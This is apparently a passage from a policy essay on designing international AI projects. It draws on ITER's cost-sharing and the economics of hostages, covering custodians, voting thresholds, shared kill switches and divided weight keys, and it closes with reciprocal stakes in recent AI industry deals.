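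According to the ITER Organization's *ITER Members*, the members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings. This prepares each member's industry for the next step after ITER, a prototype power plant, so the members have shared out many of the components. Six of the seven make magnets, for example, and five make parts of the blanket, which lines the inside of the reactor. According to the organization's *Sharing the ITER pie*, six members supply one set of superconducting cables, and two of them wind it into coils.

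Under a split of this kind, several members learn to do the same thing. The US Department of Energy's copy of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* also requires members to give one another irrevocable, royalty-free licences, for publicly funded fusion research, to anything protectable that they invent during the project. These licences remain valid if a member leaves. US ITER's *~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science* presents this access as a bargain, since the United States pays about 9 per cent of the construction costs and can use all the technology and scientific data.

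The ITER treaty gives more protection to trade secrets that members had before the project. The ITER Organization can use them to build and run the reactor, but other members have to seek a commercial licence or buy the parts. Copying these rules for an AI project would be awkward because most of the valuable methods would be trade secrets. Members could withhold the methods they already had, while everyone would keep access to whatever they developed together.

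Any member except the host, the European Union, may announce its withdrawal once the treaty has been in force for ten years. A departing member still owes its share of the construction cost and, if it leaves after the reactor starts operating, its share of the dismantling cost. These debts reduce what it gains by leaving only if it pays them. They are promises to pay rather than hostages, because the treaty provides for consultation and mediation but disputes go to arbitration only if the parties agree.

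China shows how much a member can build alongside a joint project. *Introduction of Fusion Research Activities at SWIP* (Zhong, 2026) lists nine packages of ITER components that a single Chinese institute is responsible for. The institute has delivered all the supports for ITER's magnets, which weigh more than 1,600 tonnes, and signed a contract in December 2025 to mass-produce panels for the reactor's inner wall. It also runs China's largest tokamak, the same doughnut-shaped type of reactor as ITER, and is building a campus in Shanghai to design fusion power plants.

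Another Chinese institute is building a reactor called BEST in Hefei. EUROfusion's *Europe and China Strengthen Ties for Fusion Future* describes BEST as embodying a partnership that Europe and China built through decades of cooperation in ITER and elsewhere. BEST's chief engineer told reporters that his team had "fully mastered key technologies", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The target for producing net energy and electricity is around 2030, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates nuclear fusion engineering, targeting power generation demonstration by 2030* (2026). ITER does not expect to be fully operational until 2039.

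It is hard to tell how much of this China owes to ITER. Zhong's institute dates from 1965 and has built more than twenty fusion devices, so China would probably have had a strong programme anyway. But making parts for ITER gave Chinese engineers practice with components that a power plant would also need, which must have increased what China could do alone.

Even so, China has not left. Yan, a professor in Hefei, expects BEST and ITER together to reduce the risks of China's later reactors, so ITER's results are still useful to China despite its own large programme. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia has also stayed, although Europe imposed sanctions on it after the invasion of Ukraine. A high exit value does not break up a project if staying remains attractive, and ITER's members want knowledge that they do not lose by sharing. The members of an AI project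 would have more reason to leave, because a leading model gives a state a much larger advantage when others do not have it.

### What splitting costs

ITER's delays are the usual warning against dividing a project among governments. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, a Romanian summary of an Economist report, gives 2016 as the original completion date. The estimated cost has risen from $18 billion to $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars. Michel Claessens, who has studied ITER, blames part of the trouble on governments that each insisted on making critical components. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, says that no member's contribution is indispensable, but that finding replacements can cause delays. Being able to replace members makes hold-up less dangerous, but it requires several members to learn the same skills.

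A talk to the American Physical Society, *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?*, traces the problem to management. The members' own agencies deliver more than 90 per cent of the hardware, and the director-general is responsible for the whole project but cannot control their work. There was no effective procedure for settling disputes between them.

The delays had other causes besides splitting. The ITER Organization's *2023 ITER annual report* attributes them to the pandemic, the difficulty of making and assembling components that nobody had made before, and faults in the vacuum vessel and cooling pipes. A single government would have faced some of these problems too. Assembly has since improved. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), the sixth of the nine sections of the reactor's core was installed in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule.

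Delay also reduces what members gain from staying, because competitors keep advancing. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* reports the view that technological advances have overtaken some of ITER's components. According to Antena 3, the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects to produce its first plasma by 2027, while ITER will not do so before 2033. A similar delay would do far more harm in AI, where a model can lose its lead within months.

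Spreading one training run across distant sites would also slow it down, because the chips constantly exchange results and long-distance connections delay this. Belfield cites a 2022 experiment in which training a model with 1.3 billion parameters in this way took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. That model was tiny by current standards and methods have improved since, so the figure is only a rough guide. Abecassis and colleagues cite a French-British collaboration that is developing distributed training between national computing centres. They still expect concentrated computing to perform better, but only marginally.

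If the 2022 figures applied, a run that took 100 days at one site would take 170 to 230 days. The extra two to four months is about as long as the three-month lag that Abecassis and colleagues report for some open models in certain capabilities. The project might then spend billions on a model only slightly better than one its members could download for free.

The members can avoid most of this cost by dividing the work by type instead of dividing the training run. The run could take place at one site in B's territory, on A's chips, with C's researchers and data. Members could do other tasks separately, such as adapting the finished model for hospitals or answering users' queries, but running the model at home requires a copy of the weights. Abecassis and colleagues describe this work as the easiest to run independently, yet it would also raise members' exit values most.

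Secrecy would slow the project too. If no team knew the whole training recipe, a departing researcher could not take it home, but the teams would find it harder to spot one another's mistakes. Belfield expects that the security governments use for their most sensitive work would hamper recruitment and slow research. It could involve windowless rooms, travel restrictions and a ban on ordinary messaging software. The members could limit these measures to the few people who see the complete recipe or handle the weights, though that group would probably include the best researchers.

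In the three-member example, splitting reduced the project's value by 30 out of 300. Suppose the loss were larger and each member's staying value fell to 75. Even with hostages of 20 each, A and C would together get 150 by staying and 160 by leaving, so each would have to post at least 25. The more the split slows the project, the larger the hostages it needs. Partners that already trust the host might do better to put everything in its territory and ask it for one large hostage. Rivals are more likely to accept the slower project, because otherwise the host could take almost everything from them without leaving.

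## Who holds the hostages and what triggers their loss

In the three-member example, hostages of 20 each stopped A and C from leaving together only because A and C would have lost them. Whether a member loses its hostage depends on the custodian, which can mistakenly take the hostage of a member that kept its word or spare the hostage of a member that broke it. A custodian that habitually spares hostages does harm before anyone has cheated, because a member that expects to get its hostage back even if it leaves has no more reason to stay than one that never gave a hostage.

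### Three kinds of custodian

The other partner is the simplest custodian and often the default one. Once the chip state's processors arrive in the valley, the host state holds them, whether or not anyone calls them a hostage. A partner that could use the hostage may contrive a breach to keep it. That partner may also do nothing after a real breach, because it fears the defector or hopes to join it.

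A neutral third party, such as a bank or an outside government, has less reason to invent a breach if it cannot keep what it seizes. But it has to find out what happened inside a secret project, and the defector may buy it off, as the research state bought off the outside government in an earlier example. Neutral parties are also hard to find when the project is building advanced AI. A government strong enough to defy the United States or China will care which of them wins, and a bank must obey its home government.

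Members can also divide control among themselves, using a device that acts only when an agreed number of them consent. Secret sharing, a cryptographic method for this, splits a key into pieces so that, for example, any six of nine restore it and any five reveal nothing. No single member can then wrongly take a hostage, though a large enough group can. If too few members agree, nobody can act.

The number of votes required to punish a member determines whether the group is more likely to punish an innocent member or let a cheater go unpunished. Suppose eight members vote on whether a ninth has cheated. After a suspicious but innocent event, each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly voting to punish. After real cheating, each has a 70 per cent chance of voting to punish, since some will miss the evidence and others will ignore it.

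| Votes needed | Chance of punishing an innocent member | Chance of punishing a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 6% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 99% |
| 6 | Less than one in a million | 55% |
| 8 | Practically zero | 6% |

Requiring all eight votes would let nearly every cheat go free. Requiring three would work well both for catching cheats and for sparing honest members, but the figures assume that the members judge independently. Members that rely on the same ally's intelligence service would make the same mistakes, and a powerful defector would lobby all eight at once.

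### The empty threat

There is a more basic objection to hostages, which applies to any custodian that has to make a decision after a breach:

1. A hostage deters a member only if the member expects to lose it after a breach.
2. Whether the member loses it depends on what the custodian decides once the breach has happened.
3. By then the damage is done, and destroying the hostage brings the custodian nothing. It may even cost something, such as retaliation, or the payment the defector would have made to get the hostage back.
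4. The custodian does whatever is best for it at the time.

The custodian will therefore spare the hostage. The member can foresee this, so the hostage deters nothing.

Suppose the research state has posted its hostage of 7 with the chip state and then leaves with the weights. The chip state now has 2. It would have only 1 if it destroyed the hostage and the research state retaliated, but 3 if it sold the hostage back for 1, so it sells. The research state ends up with 24, more than the 20 it would have got by staying.

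An online study note on Williamson's 1983 article rejects his whole argument on these grounds. According to the note, the only question is whether executing the hostage is "subgame perfect", that is, still the holder's best move when the time comes. The note excuses Williamson because his article may predate the concept, but the economist Reinhard Selten had introduced it in 1965.

The objection is right about hostages that are worthless to the holder, but it is much weaker against the collateral in Williamson's main model, because a supplier that values a forfeited deposit as much as the buyer does will be willing to keep it. Partners can avoid contrived breaches by choosing a hostage that is of no use to the holder, but this weakens the threat, because the holder then has no reason to carry it out.

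A hostage that its holder can't use still gives the holder bargaining power. If the chip state bargained well and got half of the hostage's value, the research state would lose 3.5 by leaving, which is less than the 5 needed to keep it in the project. With the same split, a hostage worth more than 10 would be enough. Partners that expect to bargain after a breach should therefore ask for hostages worth roughly twice what the stay condition suggests.

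People sometimes punish even when they gain nothing by it. Friedman notes that the wolf Fenrir's threat to bite off Tyr's hand was believable because Fenrir lost nothing by doing it. Friedman thinks King Stephen, who spared his hostage William Marshal, might have had a better chance of winning the civil war if he had made himself the sort of man who carries out threats even when they no longer serve a purpose. A government's voters may demand revenge, but the government can also back down or lose the next election.

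### Making the loss certain

One answer is to make forfeiture automatic, so that the custodian has no decision to make. Raub's Hostage Game assumes this. In practice, an automatic rule can respond only to facts that can be defined in advance and checked, such as a missed payment, so it cannot distinguish an accident from a deliberate breach. Whoever set up the rule may also be able to cancel it, and after a breach the victim may agree to do so in return for payment from the defector. The rule's strength therefore depends on how hard it is to buy the consent of the most reluctant member or outsider who must agree to cancel it.

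With an ordinary off-switch, the machines run until somebody stops them, so a frightened or bribed custodian helps the defector by doing nothing. A better design requires several members to regularly approve use of the machines or the weights, which otherwise stop working, so the defector needs active help from those members. Belfield describes a scheme in which chips would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it with its own cryptographic signature, which he compares to giving each party a veto. He adds that such chips still need research and development. Like any veto, they would also expose the project to hold-up.

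Repeated dealings can also make a custodian's threat credible. If it spares a hostage today, others will expect it to spare the next one too. Suppose that carrying out the threat reduces its payoff by c now, while a reputation for carrying out threats adds b in each later round. With δ again measuring its patience, it will carry out the threat when c is at most bδ/(1 − δ). With c at 1 and b at 0.5, δ must be at least two thirds. If the custodian holds hostages for ten such projects, b is 5 and δ need be only one sixth. This favours a specialised institution with many clients over a partner whose one joint project has just collapsed. But even such a custodian may face what Raub calls a "golden opportunity" to cheat, if the defector offers it a share of an advanced AI system.

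The most reliable hostages are those that a member loses simply by leaving, like the house that Raub's employee buys near his job. A member that leaves a joint project loses access to a centrally held model and to the chips its partners have yet to deliver. This loss doesn't depend on a custodian's courage or honesty. But it lasts only as long as the parties remain apart, and both sides may soon want to trade again. A member that leaves for a good reason also loses as much as one that betrays its partners.

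The objection is weakest when the hostage is also something the defector needs. Suppose the research state also hosts the data centre and keeps the machines when it leaves, but the chip state can switch them off from abroad. If the machines keep running, the research state gets 25 and the chip state gets 2. If the chip state switches them off, the research state gets 10, and the chip state gets 5 because its rival no longer pulls ahead. Switching them off is therefore the chip state's best move, which makes the threat credible. The research state could pay the chip state between 3 and 15 to leave them on. If they split the benefit evenly, the payment would be 9 and the research state would end up with 16, less than the 20 it gets by staying. It would leave only if it could buy the chip state's consent for less than 5, or if it had already finished with the machines.

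### A draft treaty for nine founders

The philosopher William MacAskill combines several of these devices in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, which includes a draft treaty. He models the project on Intelsat, the satellite communications body that the United States and its allies founded in 1964, and expects many of his specifics to be wrong.

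The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and very large companies could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, and leaves China out because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it.

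The United States would receive 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that refrain from training frontier models on their own. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Votes would also be proportional to equity, but companies would have no votes. Members would stop frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

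A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all founding members could access. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and unlocking them would take at least six founders.

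MacAskill says the switches and the divided weights are there in case the United States takes full control after creating artificial general intelligence (AGI). The United States would pay for 52 per cent of the project and host half of the machines. If the money went mostly into machines, it could seize those on its own soil and keep nearly all the computing power it had paid for. The data centres abroad are therefore a poor hostage on their own, and most of the deterrent has to come from the switches. The other eight founders would pay 15 per cent and host the other half of the machines. They would gain far more hardware than they had paid for by seizing those machines, but they would not have the American company that knew how to use it best.

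The divided weights would constrain the United States more. It would need five partners to unlock them, while the other eight founders could do so without it. But this protects the model only while it is locked, and members have to unlock the weights to use them. After that, a great deal depends on who controls the site. If the United States defected, it would also keep the company that trained the model, including its staff and methods, and could have them work on a replacement. The strongest remaining penalty might be the loss of Dutch lithography machines and other chip-making supplies, which MacAskill mentions these countries could threaten to withhold.

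The switches and keys matter because they work without a vote, and voting would not help the other founders much. The draft treaty counts enforcement as a major decision, and the United States could block any vote against itself because everyone else together has at most 48 per cent. Early on, if only the founders had bought shares and only they voted, the United States would have 78 per cent of the votes, more than the two thirds required. The only restraint would then be the rule that six founders must agree, which appears in MacAskill's main proposal but not in his draft treaty.

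In a footnote to the newsletter version of the proposal, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept shared kill switches. He suggests instead that each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. This limits wrongful seizure, because a founder would be destroying its own property. The threat is also believable, because the owners would already have lost any chips the United States had seized. But if ownership followed investment, the other eight founders could together destroy only 15 per cent of the chips. In another footnote, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

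### Three other designs

In Belfield's partnership, the American government decides, and its allies can only object or withdraw. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which ranked partner countries in three tiers by contribution. The allies would post most of the hostages, because their money and equipment would be on American soil. If the United States shut them out, it would lose little except their future help. Belfield mentions that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project but got no access to the atomic bomb after the war. Neither country held anything that the United States would lose by excluding it.

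At the other extreme, members could put most of their advanced chips in a few sites under a single international organisation. It would punish violations in steps, first restricting a member's access to the best models and eventually cutting its computing power. The members would keep a separate off-switch that a minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could use against the organisation's wishes, so a majority could not protect a dangerous project by agreeing to ignore violations. With nine members, 30 per cent means three, the threshold that did well in the voting example. Each site would still be on some state's territory, so the off-switch would have to work even if the host seized the building. Strong states might also reserve the right to attack a site as a last resort, but that threat would have almost no credibility against a nuclear-armed host.

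A company could also lead the project and sell shares to governments, funds and ordinary investors around the world. The host government would promise not to nationalise it, and the company would place some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke that promise. Foreign investors would rely on property law, which is much older and better tested than any new AI treaty. Rich and powerful citizens of the host country would also hold shares, so they would lose money if their government took the company, without anyone having to decide to punish it. But investors would depend on the host's own courts for protection, and a government that expected its security to depend on AI might take the company even if shareholders were very angry.

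| Design | Who holds the hostages | What the host keeps if it defects | Who can stop the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | The founders, each holding some of the others' stakes | Its half of the machines if the switches fail, and the company's staff and methods | The founders, through the kill switches |
| Belfield | The United States | Nearly everything | The United States |
| One international organisation | The organisation | The sites on its soil if the off-switch fails | The organisation, or a minority of members |
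| A company with shareholders worldwide | The host's courts, and governments with data centres | The domestic sites, staff and weights | The host government |

Belfield's plan is probably the easiest to start, because it requires the strongest member to give up the least. The plans that better restrain the host depend on switches and keys that the host would have to accept while it could still refuse.

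### What counts as a breach

Custodians need a list of acts that lead to forfeiture, and the acts that are easiest to check are not always the ones that matter most. The Forethought treaty requires members to get the project's approval before training a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. Inspectors could estimate the number of operations from the chips used and the time taken. Members must also accept oversight to verify that they are not giving their models a meaningful ability to automate AI research, but honest experts could disagree for months about whether a model has that ability. Because better algorithms let a member do more with the same number of operations, MacAskill lets the organisation change the threshold, but its majority could use this power to turn a rival's ordinary work into a breach.

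Arms control shows how long such disputes can last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews the exit terms of earlier treaties. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still do not recognise its departure. Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and accused the Americans of violating it. The two countries also accuse each other of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. A neutral custodian holding large deposits from both would have had no version of events that both accepted.

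False alarms are therefore a serious problem, and the right response depends on whether the penalty is reversible. Members can restart a data centre that they stopped by mistake, but replacing destroyed chips would take months at least. They could let two or three members pause the machines and require more votes for a permanent forfeiture. In the voting example, a two-vote threshold would catch 99.9 per cent of cheats but cause a needless pause in about one in seventeen innocent incidents. After an inspection, members could vote again on whether to take the hostage. However, the pause would give the defector time to bargain with the members whose votes it needs.

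Some members would also be harder to judge than others. Five of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal share intelligence, and the United States supplies much of it. If the United States were the suspect, the other four countries in that group would have to judge it partly on evidence it had supplied.

### Switching off as a bargaining tool

A member that can stop the project can also threaten to stop it to get better terms. This risk is partly limited because the empty-threat objection applies to blackmail as well as to punishment. In the three-member example, B would have 90 by staying and 30 by leaving. If B threatened to destroy the machines unless the others paid it 10 more, it would lose about 60 by carrying out the threat, so A and C would be right not to believe it.

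Suppose instead that the stop is temporary and each week of idle machines costs every member 1. B can then stop the project for a few weeks and still come out ahead if the others give in and pay 10, which they may well do, particularly near the end of a training run. A reversible switch therefore does less damage in a false alarm but is more useful for extortion. The members could agree that a stop lapses after two weeks unless others support it, and that nobody may renegotiate shares while a stop is in force.

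A threat to stop for good is most believable from a member with a high exit value, because that member loses least if the project ends. In the Forethought plan, that member is the United States, which could continue alone with its own companies. Shared switches reduce this advantage only if the other founders can also switch off what the United States would use after leaving.

### Leaving a project that seems unsafe

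The stay condition assumes that it is good for members to stay, but a member may come to think that the project is about to build something dangerous. Suppose the research state, which expected 20 from staying, now sees a one in ten chance of a disaster that it values at minus 150. Its staying value falls to 3 (nine tenths of 20, minus 15). Going home without the weights would bring 8, but the state would lose its hostage of 7, so leaving is worth only 1. A large hostage can therefore keep the member with the most reason to object from leaving, even when it considers the project worse than having no project.

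International law gives little help to a member that wants to leave. According to Finke, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave if the treaty allows it or every other party agrees. The Forethought draft has no withdrawal clause, and a treaty without one generally binds its members unless they intended otherwise or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A fundamental change of circumstances can justify leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee it, and the founders of an AI project would certainly have discussed the danger of AI.

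Arms treaties usually let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Finke recommends a similar clause, with four months' notice, for agreements to limit AI development. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outside state began to catch up. If no outside state could catch up, he would omit the clause, partly because states have used such clauses in controversial ways.

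A joint project could return a member's hostage if the member leaves on safety grounds, takes no weights and runs no frontier programme of its own. The custodian would keep the hostage until the methods that the departing member's researchers remember were out of date. A member genuinely worried about safety would lose little by accepting these terms. An opportunist would have no reason to accept them, because leaving empty-handed is worth only 8 to it, while staying is worth 20. A member that sincerely believed it could build the same system more safely at home would fail this test, but its partners could not distinguish it from a rival.

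Leaving may not help the frightened member. Finke treats the main risks of AI as falling on all of humanity, including states that do not develop it. If the project continued without the research state and the danger was unchanged, leaving would bring that state nine tenths of 8, minus 15, or about minus 8, before counting the loss of its hostage. If it persuaded the others to stop, each would get 8 from a national programme, assuming those programmes stayed well short of the danger. A frightened member therefore needs the power to stop the project more than the right to leave it.

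This is a reason to make stopping easier than restarting. Under the Forethought plan, any four founders could block unlocking the weights or deploying a model, because either step needs six. A single founder might also be able to use a kill switch, though MacAskill leaves this unsettled. A member that called a safety stop could have to explain its reasons to inspectors from the other members, and could have to pay part of the cost if they found nothing. The charge would have to be small, so that a member unsure whether the danger is real would still be willing to raise the alarm.

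## Reciprocal stakes in AI deals since 2025

Since 2025, AI companies and governments have signed large deals that give one partner a stake in the other. Some of these stakes work as hostages, while others are only shared financial interests, where one partner earns more when the other prospers. For example, a company that owns shares in its supplier keeps them even if it cheats the supplier, although they may then be worth a little less.

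### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, between 2019 and October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In return it had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and other companies could build OpenAI's models into their own software only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. These exclusive rights were to last until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

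The AGI clause exposed Microsoft to a loss it could not prevent. Even if Microsoft kept every promise, it would lose rights if the partnership succeeded, and OpenAI, which stood to gain, would decide whether it had. Suppose the rights were worth 30 to Microsoft. OpenAI could then have demanded almost 30 for withholding a declaration, as long as Microsoft believed a court would uphold it. If an independent panel had to confirm the declaration, and would confirm a premature one only one time in ten, the threat of a premature declaration would be worth only 3.

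In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Much less would depend on the verdict than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even after AGI. A verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusivity and OpenAI's revenue-share payments. It would also end Microsoft's access to research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030, but Microsoft would keep its rights to the weights.

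Six months later, the companies changed the terms again in an agreement that Microsoft (2026) described as bringing greater predictability. The Decoder reports that the AGI clause is gone.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell its models | Access for developers only through Azure until AGI | Any cloud, but new products reach Azure first unless it cannot support them |
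| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | A share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technical progress |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

Each revision made leaving the partnership more attractive to both companies. In October, OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with other companies, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft in turn became free to pursue AGI alone or with others, although any system that used OpenAI's technology faced a limit on computing power if built before AGI was declared. In April, OpenAI became free to sell all its products through Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*), so the change partly recognised existing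 alternatives.

Microsoft's most specific investment is in the products it has designed around OpenAI's models. Its data centres are less specific, because other AI companies rent the same kind of capacity. If the partnership broke down, Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but would then be exposed to hold-up over renewal unless its own models were good enough by that time. Its freedom to develop them therefore protects it from hold-up, as a spare printing press protects a publisher.

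In October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, which gave the two companies a shared financial interest. Microsoft might still gain by giving its own products computing power that OpenAI needed. If this earned Microsoft 10 and reduced OpenAI's value by 30, Microsoft's shares would lose about 8, leaving it with a net gain of about 2. It would hold back only if OpenAI lost more than about 37, because 27 per cent of 37 is 10.

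The shares also make a separation easier for Microsoft to accept. If moving some work to another cloud reduced Microsoft's profit by 10 but made OpenAI worth 20 more, Microsoft's shares would recover about 5 of the loss. The stake compensates Microsoft when OpenAI leaves but does not stop it from leaving. Neither announcement gives OpenAI a matching stake in Microsoft.

OpenAI also promised in October to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. This is closer to a debt than a hostage, because OpenAI has handed over nothing that Microsoft can keep. If OpenAI stopped buying, Microsoft would have to sue and could collect only what OpenAI was able to pay. If Microsoft built data centres to fulfil such a large order, it would also depend on OpenAI having enough money to pay for it.

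### AMD and OpenAI

AMD, an AI chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, gave its customer OpenAI a stake that is much easier to lose. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the American securities regulator, includes the text of a warrant that lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it buys chips. The first stage follows delivery of chips that together draw one gigawatt of power, and OpenAI earns the full number of shares only after buying six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the last stage.

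At $600 a share, the warrant would be worth $96 billion. AMD redacted the size of the stages in its filing, but if the last stage were a sixth of the total, it would be worth at least $16 billion when OpenAI earned it. A competing supplier would then have to save OpenAI more than $16 billion on the last gigawatt to win the order. If AMD's shares stood at $300 and nobody expected them to reach $600 before the warrant expired in October 2030, a saving of $1 billion would be enough.

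The terms of AMD's warrant make it look like a hostage. OpenAI loses its right to any shares it has not yet earned, or has earned but cannot yet buy, if AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI broke it, or when the warrant expires. Apart from a narrow exception, OpenAI also cannot sell the warrant to an outsider without AMD's consent, so it cannot cash in the stake early and then leave.

But OpenAI committed to buy only the first gigawatt. If it buys nothing after that, it breaks no promise and earns fewer shares. The warrant's text describes it as an "incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases", and the companies agreed to treat it as a discount on the chips for tax purposes. The warrant is therefore a hostage for the first gigawatt and a loyalty discount for the other five. In the stay condition, the discount raises OpenAI's staying value S, and AMD's shareholders pay for it.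 A hostage posted with OpenAI's own money would have the same effect on its choice, but OpenAI would bear the risk of losing it.

AMD's hold on OpenAI also weakens as the deal succeeds, because each stage OpenAI completes leaves it with fewer shares to lose, and it can sell the ones it has bought. AMD could have had a stronger hold by requiring OpenAI to keep the shares until the last delivery, but OpenAI would probably have valued them less.

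AMD faces a different risk, that of reserving factory capacity for orders that never come, though it can sell the same chips to others. Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge* puts its similar agreement with Meta at up to $60 billion over five years. The work that AMD's and OpenAI's engineers do together is a more specific investment, because neither company could easily sell that experience to anyone else. According to OpenAI, the two companies share expertise to improve each other's product plans and have done so over several generations of chips.

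AMD loses nothing under the warrant by delivering late. A long delay could even save its shareholders money, because OpenAI might miss the 2030 deadline. AMD would also gain by ending the agreement just before a large stage of the warrant vests, which is the same temptation Williamson's supplier faces when it can keep a buyer's deposit. The risk is probably small, because AMD would lose a major customer and OpenAI could challenge AMD's stated reason in court.

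In the quarter that ended in September 2026, AMD recorded a charge of $1.07 billion for OpenAI's and Meta's warrants as deliveries increased. AMD's finance chief said the company would issue new shares only once its customers met the remaining conditions, and promised more guidance in 2027. According to AMD's filing, in the copy published by Boardroom Alpha, the last stage of Meta's warrant has the same $600 share-price target as OpenAI's. Business Standard reports that Meta's warrant has no share-price targets, but the filing is better evidence.

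Other chip companies have copied the idea. Cerebras has given warrants to OpenAI, Marvell to Google, and Qualcomm to Amazon. AMD did the reverse with OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, agreeing to invest in its customer. A supplier that owns part of its customer has the same kind of interest in it as Microsoft has in OpenAI, but the customer loses nothing by switching to another supplier.

### OpenAI and Cursor

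Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among AI models from several companies. It had bought access to OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX, the rocket and AI company led by Elon Musk, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access on 12 November and would not supply new models before then.

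OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI argued that it could not trust the new owner, SpaceX, because Musk's social network had broken an earlier contract and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. SpaceX now owns both the social network and xAI. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any terms. Fortune (2026) describes the purchase as a way for SpaceX to compete with coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cut Cursor off.

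Cursor depended on OpenAI for access, while OpenAI would lose only one customer's business by cancelling. OpenAI had put up no stake that it would forfeit, and Cursor's only protection under the contract was a notice period of at most 76 days. If Cursor had depended on OpenAI more heavily, that would have been very little time to rebuild its product.

Cursor had mostly protected itself by using several suppliers. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that its chief executive replied that OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of its users' traffic. He had reason to play down the effect of losing them, and that share may understate the loss if customers used those models for their hardest problems. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for its models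 in Cursor, and SpaceX was already training a model jointly with Cursor before its purchase of the company closed.

OpenAI also could not cut off everyone who used its models inside Cursor. International Business Times reports that users could bring their own OpenAI accounts or reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's clouds. OpenAI had itself expanded these options when it won the freedom to sell through any cloud. If a member of a joint project planned to punish a partner by withdrawing access to a model, it would similarly have to control every route to the model, including those its other partners run.

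SpaceX's agreement with Cursor contains the clearest hostage in any of these deals. Free Press Journal reports that in April SpaceX received an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion and had to pay a $10 billion break-up fee if it did not. Like the buyer's hostage in Williamson's model, the fee lowers the minimum value at which SpaceX would buy Cursor, from $60 billion to $50 billion. The fee would also have compensated Cursor for the buyers and suppliers it had lost by working with SpaceX.

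A similar pledge might have kept OpenAI's models in Cursor. SpaceX could have deposited money that it would forfeit if an independent auditor found it had misused the models, for example to train a rival. But OpenAI would have had to detect the misuse, and a deposit would not have changed OpenAI's commercial reason for leaving.

### The United States and the United Arab Emirates

In the Emirati deal, both partners are states, and each places something valuable on the other's territory. In May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would use American chips. In return, the Emirates would finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and would tighten controls on passing the technology to others. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi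 AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The authorisation and the investment pledge do not establish how many chips have arrived or how many American data centres the Emirates have paid for.

The chips and the buildings expose their owners to different risks. American companies would struggle to retrieve their chips from Abu Dhabi against the host's wishes, but the chips will be outdated within a few years, and the Emirates will want new ones. The buildings in the United States will last for decades and cannot be moved. The Emirates could sell their share of the buildings, though probably at a loss if Washington had just turned against them.

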